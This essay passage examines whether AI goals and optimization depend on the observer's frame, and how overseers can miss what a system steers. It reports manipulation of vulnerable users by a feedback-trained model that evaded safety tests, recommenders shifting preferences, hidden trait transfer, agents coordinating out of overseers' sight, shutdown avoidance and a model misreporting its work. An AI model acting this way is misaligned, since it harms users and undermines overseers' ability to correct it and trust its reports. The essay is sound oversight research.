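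Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden variable natural if it can be inferred from each batch of observations and explains everything the batches share. They show that an observer can be sure a variable that explains what the batches share will translate into everyone else's terms only if it is at least approximately natural. They also show that natural variables don't always exist. The observers must agree beforehand on what they observe, how to divide it into batches, and what probabilities to assign. The theorem therefore removes some dependence on the observer but not the dependence on these choices. It also doesn't distinguish goals from other variables, since the bowl's lowest point can be inferred from either of two batches of runs with the ball.

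With these rules, the ball passes Flint's test whether we describe it by its distance from the middle or by its height. The cap fails the test for keeping the water in, whether the description covers only the bottle or the whole room, because escaped molecules don't return. The ripples are padding for that claim. A good chess program passes for the goal of winning, whether we describe the game by the pieces on the board or by the computer's memory, and it can often still win if someone removes one of its pawns.

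The rules concern variables, however, and barely restrict the rest of the frame. The ball still doesn't count as an optimizer over a horizon of one second, and neither does the chess program against a strong enough opponent. The rules also don't distinguish the ball from the program.

A test for changes of rule does not separate the ball from a finished chess program, because both follow fixed rules. The ball always moves against the slope beneath it, even if someone reshapes the bowl, so by Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem no coarser description that keeps the slope can make it a non-trivial agent. The program always uses the same rule to choose a move from each position, and it would go on trying to give checkmate even if someone changed the game so that the checkmated player won.

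| System and claim | Flint's test in the admitted frames | Does its rule change when the world works differently? | What can still reverse the result of Flint's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball: coming to rest in the middle | Passes | No, if the description includes the slope | A horizon of one second, or a push over the rim |
| Bottle cap: keeping the water in | Fails | No | Nothing among the frames above |
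| Chess program: winning | Passes | Only if the boundary includes its training | A much stronger opponent |

If the program learned by playing against itself, repeating its training under the game's new rules would produce a different player. The program is therefore a candidate for agency if the boundary includes its training, while a ball in a natural valley has no such process to include. None of the three rules specifies whether the boundary may include training.

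## AI systems that steer variables their overseers do not track

An overseer needs a description short enough to work with, so she leaves out most of what could vary, just as the rule against padding leaves out the ripples in the bottle. Leaving variables out is harmless as long as nothing steers them. Ripples die away by themselves, but an AI system can keep pushing an untracked variable in one direction for as long as it runs.

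### Two bits, one of them visible

Suppose a machine's state is two bits and the overseer records only the first. Her coarse-graining turns four detailed states into two, because 00 and 01 both count as 0, and 10 and 11 both count as 1. At each step, a fair coin sets the first bit and an AI system sets the second to 1. In the full description, the machine goes from any of four states to one of two, 01 or 11. In the overseer's description, it can start in either of two states and end in either of the same two. By the ratio of basin to target, the amount of optimization is

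full description: log₂(4/2) = 1 bit

overseer's description: log₂(2/2) = 0 bits.

More data won't help her, because the first bit comes from the same fair coin whether or not the system is running. Any statistic she calculates from it, such as the average or the longest run of ones, has the same probability distribution in both cases. In her frame, she is correct that nothing is optimizing.

In practice, an untracked variable often affects a tracked one. Suppose that in a random 10% of steps, the first bit copies the previous value of the second instead of following the coin. The first bit then equals 1 in 55% of steps (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55). The overseer would need about 400 steps for the excess over 50% to reach two standard errors, and even then she would know only that something favours ones.

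The system may *pursue* a 1 in the second bit or merely *affect* the bit, the way a printer warms a room. Kenton and colleagues' test on the mouse would distinguish these cases. If someone rewired the machine so that the system's usual action produced a 0, only a system that pursued a 1 would learn to act differently. But the test requires access to the second bit, which the overseer doesn't have.

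### Learners that change their own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. Suppose the developers of a news recommender track only how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its accuracy by learning what its users like or by changing them so that they are easier to predict, and the developers can't tell which happened from accuracy alone.

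Their first test is a program that predicts two random numbers. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error on one number but removes the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A program that learns only from its current error shouldn't learn to do this, because the higher guess increases that error on average.

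In the second test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained the program only on the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary learning programs almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often gave up present performance for later gains, although the reward was unchanged.

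The best evidence that something was pursuing the later gains comes from a different outer loop, which maximized the total reward over a fixed number of rounds. The programs cooperated only when the total covered more than one round and so included some of the later benefit. Since no program inside the loop looked ahead, the programs and the outer loop together seem to have been pursuing those gains.

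But cooperation alone doesn't show that a program is pursuing future rewards. A program using Q-learning, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came right after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated what cooperating earned in the current round.

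Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. Interests change in this simulation whatever the recommender does, so ordinary training affected them too. But the extra change suggests that the outer loop was exploiting the shift, especially since the extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%. The evidence is weaker than in the game, though. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that one program's sacrifice benefits another, had largely stopped the behaviour in the two simple tests, but it didn't work here.

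### Recommenders that shift preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences they could read directly. Each preference was a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees but were more predictable near certain other directions, where a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. The researchers scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

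| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that tracks only engagement sees only the first row and picks the long-term recommender. But its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing by their initial preferences.

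The short-term recommender's reward did not depend on users' later preferences, so its effect on them was only a side effect. The long-term recommender received more reward when it made users predictable, and it shifted their preferences much further, which suggests that it pursued the shift as a means to engagement. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which such a system would act on this incentive, so the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is. A sharper test would make users equally predictable whatever their preferences, retrain the long-term recommender and check whether it still shifted those preferences.

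The last column shows the results when they penalized the recommender for moving users away from the two comparison preferences. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, although it is about 30%. The penalty also requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable, since people change their minds for good reasons too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and concludes that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

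Evidence also comes from an experiment on real users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through it. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would therefore not have detected its influence.

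This experiment shows that the algorithm affected political opinions, but not that it pursued them. An algorithm that promoted popular posts might have had the same effect. To show that it did pursue them, someone would have to change which opinions lead to more engagement and see whether the algorithm started promoting different ones.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing pursuit. The researchers trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' positive and negative ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like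 this, the model learned to encourage their urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

The model gave harmful encouragement where this earned good ratings and withheld it elsewhere, so training seems to have optimized for approval. The harm to users was a side effect that no rating measured. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even a test designed to detect this harm could miss it if the sample left out the affected users. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

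### Lists of numbers that transmit a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one language model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives an instruction saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. In the original experiments, it removed 23–38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). A "student" that starts as the same base model as the teacher then trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

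The filter is an overseer that uses a very coarse description, since it treats all correctly formatted lists as the same. The teacher's instruction changes how likely each of those lists is, and the student learns from that change in probabilities.

How much of the trait a student acquires depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights freely. A low-rank adapter adds a correction to each weight matrix that can act in only a few directions, and its rank is the number of directions. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter.

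Nief and colleagues found the effect strongest at intermediate ranks and concluded that it was an artefact of adapters. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect declined steadily as the rank rose. Penalizing large changes to the weights strengthened it in high-rank adapters, and so did adding more distinct lists. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports a stronger effect with more data, in models that process images as well as text. If Feng and colleagues are right, a developer who restricts training to prevent side effects may strengthen this one.

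The effect does not always occur. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used faithful paraphrases instead of numbers as data, two of five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also notes that subliminal learning appears brittle.

A developer can also miss the trait by testing for it in the wrong way. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of their base model, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

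There is no evidence that the teacher pursued a change in the student's preferences. It only continued lists of numbers, and nothing rewarded it for changing another model. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed through numbers only if teacher and student had the same base model, though later studies found weak transfer between different ones. The teacher receives no information about the student, so it would write the same lists for a student that couldn't acquire the trait. If a teacher wrote different lists depending on which model would be trained on them, and the differences made transfer more likely, that would be evidence that it was pursuing the change.

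### What an overseer can do

One remedy is to use several descriptions at once. In the two-bit case, a second overseer who records the other bit will see only ones. But if the system instead sets the second bit to match the first, which is also one bit of optimization, each overseer sees a fair coin. They can discover that the machine is always in 00 or 11 only by comparing their records step by step. Relations between systems are just as easy to leave out when someone describes each system separately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes Greenblatt's inquiry with the evaluation organization METR.

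Another remedy is to learn the variables from data instead of choosing them in advance. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for a hidden trait without naming it first, by averaging the changes a model undergoes when trained on different datasets. Suppose training on each of 100 datasets moves the weights by 1 in the direction of the trait and by 3 in an unrelated direction of its own. In the average, the change in the direction of the trait is still 1, while the unrelated changes shrink to a combined size of 3/√100 = 0.3.

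This works only under certain assumptions, including that the trait isn't useful for the tasks in the datasets. That assumption is plausible for lists of numbers, since a love of cats doesn't help a model continue them. But the long-term recommender changed its users' preferences because that raised engagement. The method may therefore work better for traits that a system picks up by accident in training than for variables that it steers as a means to its goal.

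Carroll and colleagues used a different kind of learned variable, users' preferences estimated from their clicks. The estimates correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but they overrated the unpenalized one. Scored by initial preferences, its recommendations had an estimated value of 1.28 and a true value of −0.08. The method also relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to clicks. No method can learn a variable that leaves no trace in the data. For example, nobody could recover the second bit from a record of the first if the two were independent.

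The best way to tell whether a system pursues a variable or only affects it is to intervene, for example by rewiring the two-bit machine or retraining the recommender on equally predictable users. An overseer can also intervene inside the system. Nief and colleagues switched off a student's adapter only where it processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the preference largely disappeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gave the teacher its bias by adding a known vector to its activations, then found part of that vector in the student's activations. This makes the bias easier to trace only for someone who already has the vector.

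A negative result is harder to interpret. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to exploit an opportunity because it lacks capacity or training, or by chance. More training could reveal the behaviour. Attempts to remove a behaviour can also hide it. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, the models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behaviour hardly decreased. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

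### Why no list of variables is complete

Suppose a machine has 20 bits. Fair coin flips set the first 19, and the system sets the last one so that the number of ones is always even. Half of the possible states have an even number of ones, so this is again one bit of optimization. But any 19 of the bits, recorded together, behave exactly like 19 fair coins, so an overseer who leaves out any one bit will find no sign of the optimization.

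If she records all 20 bits and checks the right combination, a few dozen steps are enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation. A toy machine can have a complete list of variables, but nobody can write one for a real machine and the people it affects. Any incomplete list treats some different states as the same, and a system could steer towards one of those states over another. Recording the position and speed of every molecule would distinguish these states, but nobody could do that.

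A system can steer only what it can influence, and training can select only for effects that affect the reward. An overseer can therefore start with the variables that training might have rewarded by accident. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it had begun to release in April 2025. The update had done well in automated tests, and people who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to roll the update back within days and said it would add such a test. Its early assessment was that several changes had contributed to the sycophancy, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI knew about that reward before the release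 and had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model.

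## Whether arguments about AI risk need observer-independent goals

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update without settling whether the model had a goal of pleasing people. Arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity, however, often seem to depend on the AI having a goal, because they conclude that it will act against people who are in the way of that goal. But one commenter on Filan's bottle cap example held that optimizers exist only in the mind of a person who anthropomorphizes them. If so, the claim that an AI will pursue its goal against us seems to describe how we think about the AI rather than the AI itself.

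This is a serious challenge because these arguments rely on goals to predict what a system would do in situations nobody has seen. Suppose the server agent has restarted the backup on 300 nights. "It wants the backup to run" and "it restarts the backup when the note includes that instruction" both fit all 300 nights. Only the first suggests that the agent might resist an administrator who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If the goal exists only in the description, preferring the first description can't make resistance any more likely.

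List points out that people are also made of mindless parts. Courts still distinguish premeditated crimes from harm caused by sleepwalkers, and economists and historians still explain what people do by their aims. A burglar is just as dangerous if his goals are only a way of describing him. But this doesn't show that predictions based on goals will work for AI systems, because we have much less experience of what they do when someone gets in their way than we have with people.

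### Instrumental convergence without goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as resources or staying switched on, are useful for so many goals that many different agents would pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: these things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
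- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third. The paper's author would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

We can restate the idea without mentioning goals. Suppose an operator sends the server agent a stop command at midnight, and we check at eight in the morning whether it is still running. As a baseline, we disconnect the agent's tools so nothing it writes can affect the machine. If the command works in 99 of 100 runs with the tools disconnected and in 60 of 100 with them connected, the agent's actions have lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points. A broken switch would also keep the agent running, but in both conditions.

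Instrumental convergence then becomes the claim that systems built for very different tasks tend to preserve the same few outcomes in this way, such as continuing to run or keeping access to money and computers. Testing this claim requires choosing a frame, but not deciding what any of the systems wants. Ordinary and catastrophic pursuit differ in the class of perturbations the system can withstand. A system that gets around one operator's command may still not withstand being unplugged, let alone everything governments could do together.

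The original argument gave a reason to expect a system to resist shutdown before anyone had built it, but the restated claim is a generalization that someone has to test. Part of that reason still holds if we consider scores in training. An agent does no more work once it is shut down, so on most tasks a policy that avoids shutdown scores higher. Training would then favour avoiding shutdown if shutdowns happen during training and the agent can affect them. If they don't happen, we can only guess whether an agent that has learned to get round other obstacles would also try to avoid being switched off.

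*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* takes its wider argument for AI risk from Joe Carlsmith, whose premises concern the period up to 2070. Most of these premises can also be restated without assuming that goals are observer-independent.

| Carlsmith's premise | Version without goals |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI | People will be able to build machines that bring about difficult outcomes despite obstacles |
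| There will be strong incentives to do so | Unchanged |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | It will be much harder to build machines that behave acceptably everywhere than ones that do so where buyers look |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people | Some of these machines will gain or keep control of important resources when people try to stop them |
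| This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity | People's attempts to regain control will eventually fail everywhere |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | Unchanged |

The translation loses some detail. One agent in the paper was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. We could say that it wanted not to see dry tomatoes, that it wanted reward, or that it merely repeated what had earned reward before. The tomatoes dry out whichever description we choose, but the descriptions suggest different things about what the agent would do if someone took the bucket away, so they are still useful as hypotheses.

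The paper expresses doubt that misalignment will become severe enough for a catastrophe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to test drugs. GPT-4o rejected this plan for sensible moral reasons when the paper's author proposed it. This is some evidence that a capable model won't take such an instruction so literally. But the evidence comes from an answer in a conversation, whereas the fourth premise concerns what a system with tools does when people try to stop it.

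### Does competence imply a goal?

Coherence arguments are attempts to derive something like a goal from competence alone. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. Starting with an apple, she swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and has lost three pence. A very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses. The usual conclusion is that it would act as if it maximized expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

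In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because one can always be defined that rewards exactly that behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards those twitches, although it has no goal in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that this reasoning is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

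Shah's construction depends on the choice of state variables. A trader who pays for three trades and ends up with her original apple has clearly lost if an outcome is a snapshot, such as "has an apple and three pence less". But if an outcome is a whole history, having the apple after three trades differs from keeping it all along, and she may prefer the history with the trades. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system would care only about snapshots. He also notes that in a world without chance, the main theorem behind these arguments requires little more than transitivity, which means that a system that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. It would be strange if transitivity alone made a system dangerous.

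In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directedness. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Training could also create this pressure. Developers usually reward later results, such as a working program or a won game, so a system that repeats the same steps without making progress scores badly and training changes it.

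This is a better reason to expect goal-directed systems than any coherence theorem, and Shah accepts arguments of this kind. But the argument then depends on what developers reward. An experiment like the one that moved the mouse's cheese could show whether training has made a system sensitive to later results.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to show that worries about power-seeking don't just come from anthropomorphism. Their reward functions assign a number to every state of an environment. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The proof doesn't single out any reward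 function as the agent's real goal.

A small example shows where "most" comes from. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one where it is off and three where it is on, and only its long-run reward matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters. For an environment with the same four long-run options, Turner and colleagues' original result guaranteed that staying on is optimal in at least half of the assignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three quarters and shows that more symmetries strengthen the tendency. It suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

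These fractions depend on the state space. The calculations below describe the same machine in different ways and assign each state a separate random reward between 0 and 1.

| Description of the machine | Reward functions that favour staying on |
|---|---|
| One "off" state, three running states | 75% |
| One "off" state, all running states merged | 50% |
| The agent can choose one of ten farewell messages, but only when it shuts down | 23% (3 of 13) |
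| The agent can choose any of the ten messages whether it is on or off | 75% (30 of 40) |
| After shutdown, chance keeps moving the world among a great many states | About 88% |

In the last row, the rewards after shutdown average about 0.5, and all three running states are worse than that only one time in eight.

Adding a detail to the description doesn't change the verdict if it multiplies the options equally on both sides, but it can reverse the verdict if it adds options on only one. The result still isn't arbitrary, because a running machine can usually choose among more outcomes than a stopped one, and any description that omits this is missing something real. But the exact fraction is not very informative, because it varies with the differences we allow the reward to depend on.

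Turner and colleagues also point out that the timescale matters. If an agent cares only about the next state, and rewards follow the same distribution everywhere, an action that leads to many later options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads to few. They also note that if we consider only a reward function that rewards being off, "off" becomes the most powerful state. They deal with this by counting over rearrangements of the rewards among the states. But developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so a result about most reward functions is weak evidence about the few that developers use. Their results cover optimal policies, and they leave trained systems to later work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concludes that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

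### Deception

Arguments about deception are harder to restate in terms of outcomes. Suppose the server agent reports that it checked the backup, but the server's log shows that it didn't. The false report could come from a mistake, a habit of writing reassuring reports, or an intent to lie. To call it a lie, we would want to know about the agent's internal states, specifically whether it had registered that no check took place and whether this led it to write the false report.

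Behaviour provides some evidence. If false reports are common only when the agent has been told that nobody reads the log, they are less likely to be mistakes. But if a system recognised every test and always behaved well in tests, they would not show how it behaves elsewhere. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

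Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching AI systems in realistic simulations without attributing mental states to them, much as people learn to fly in simulators. They also discuss studies that search models' written reasoning for goals that depart from their instructions, but they consider such readings subjective. Simulations avoid that problem, but Rajcic and Søgaard say their value depends on how closely they match real life. Deception makes this limitation worse because a deceptive system could respond to the remaining differences between the simulation and real life.

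Still, we only need to find an internal state that differs between tests and real use and that changes what the system does, which is a weaker requirement than finding a goal. Researchers could alter that state during a test, so that the system processes the test as real use, and see whether its behavior changes. Two laboratories might disagree about how flexible a mapping they may use to find the state, but they could compare what happens when they change the state.

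### Letting the stakes choose the frame

We could answer the original challenge by choosing the frame based on the stakes. Whether people survive and can still correct their machines matters far more than whether the water in a bottle is rippling. This suggests tracking human survival and the ability to correct machines over a horizon of at least decades, with a perturbation class that includes whatever people would do to regain control.

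The objection that the frame then depends on human interests is correct, but the danger is no less real. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that people can eat safely. Vets study this because people care about dogs, but a dog that eats too much chocolate becomes ill whether or not anyone cares. Similarly, our interests determine which question we ask about an AI system but not its answer, so the verdict depends on the frame without being observer-relative.

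A more serious difficulty is that the stakes only partly determine which description to use. "Control" could mean that the off switch works, that people make the important decisions, or that they can reverse machines' decisions. A society that always followed its machines' advice might have control in the first sense but not in the second. Some philosophers also dispute the stakes themselves, denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

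Developers can't wait to see whether humanity loses control before fixing the system, so they have to track earlier signs, such as whether an agent obeys stop commands or uses passwords that nobody gave it. Which sign best predicts a loss of control is an empirical question, and the best predictor may be something that nobody tracks.

### Who chooses the tests

OpenAI relied on early signs of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded the scope of its tasks without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. OpenAI could make this decision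 without an agreed definition of a goal or any finding about what Astra's goals were.

But the verdict depended on the choice of tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Giving up less often and exceeding its authorization may be partly the same tendency. A model that keeps trying looks better than its predecessor when the obstacle is a difficult bug but worse when it is a missing permission, so a developer who tested only with bugs would have seen only improvement.

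Developers usually choose their own tests and have an interest in the result. The server agent's developer could count only the weights as the agent, watch a single session, never send a stop command and compare the agent with a worse predecessor, and everything in her report could still be true. Suppose a dangerous system looks harmless in 10% of the frames that a developer could defend as reasonable. If she tries 20 of them, chosen independently, the chance that the system looks harmless in at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

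One remedy is to declare the frame before testing, as medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial begins. For the server agent, a declaration might include:

- Boundary: the weights, the sampling loop, the memory file and the tools.
- Variables: whether the backup runs, whether the agent is still running after a stop command, which files it changes, and whether its reports match the log.
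- Timescale: 30 nights.
- Disturbances: stop commands, missing permissions, and edits to the memory file by the company or by an intruder.
- Baseline: the same agent with its tools disconnected.

The developer could then repeat the analysis in several other declared frames and report all the results. The choice of frame matters less if the results agree, and any disagreement can help her find the cause. For example, if the agent resists stop commands only when it has its memory file, she should read the file before retraining the weights. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly want researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use measures of goal-directedness only in suitable settings.

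Declaring a frame publicly lets a developer train the system to pass the tests. An outside evaluator could instead record some of the frames in advance and keep them secret until the tests are over, so that the developer can't train for them and the evaluator can't change them after seeing the results.
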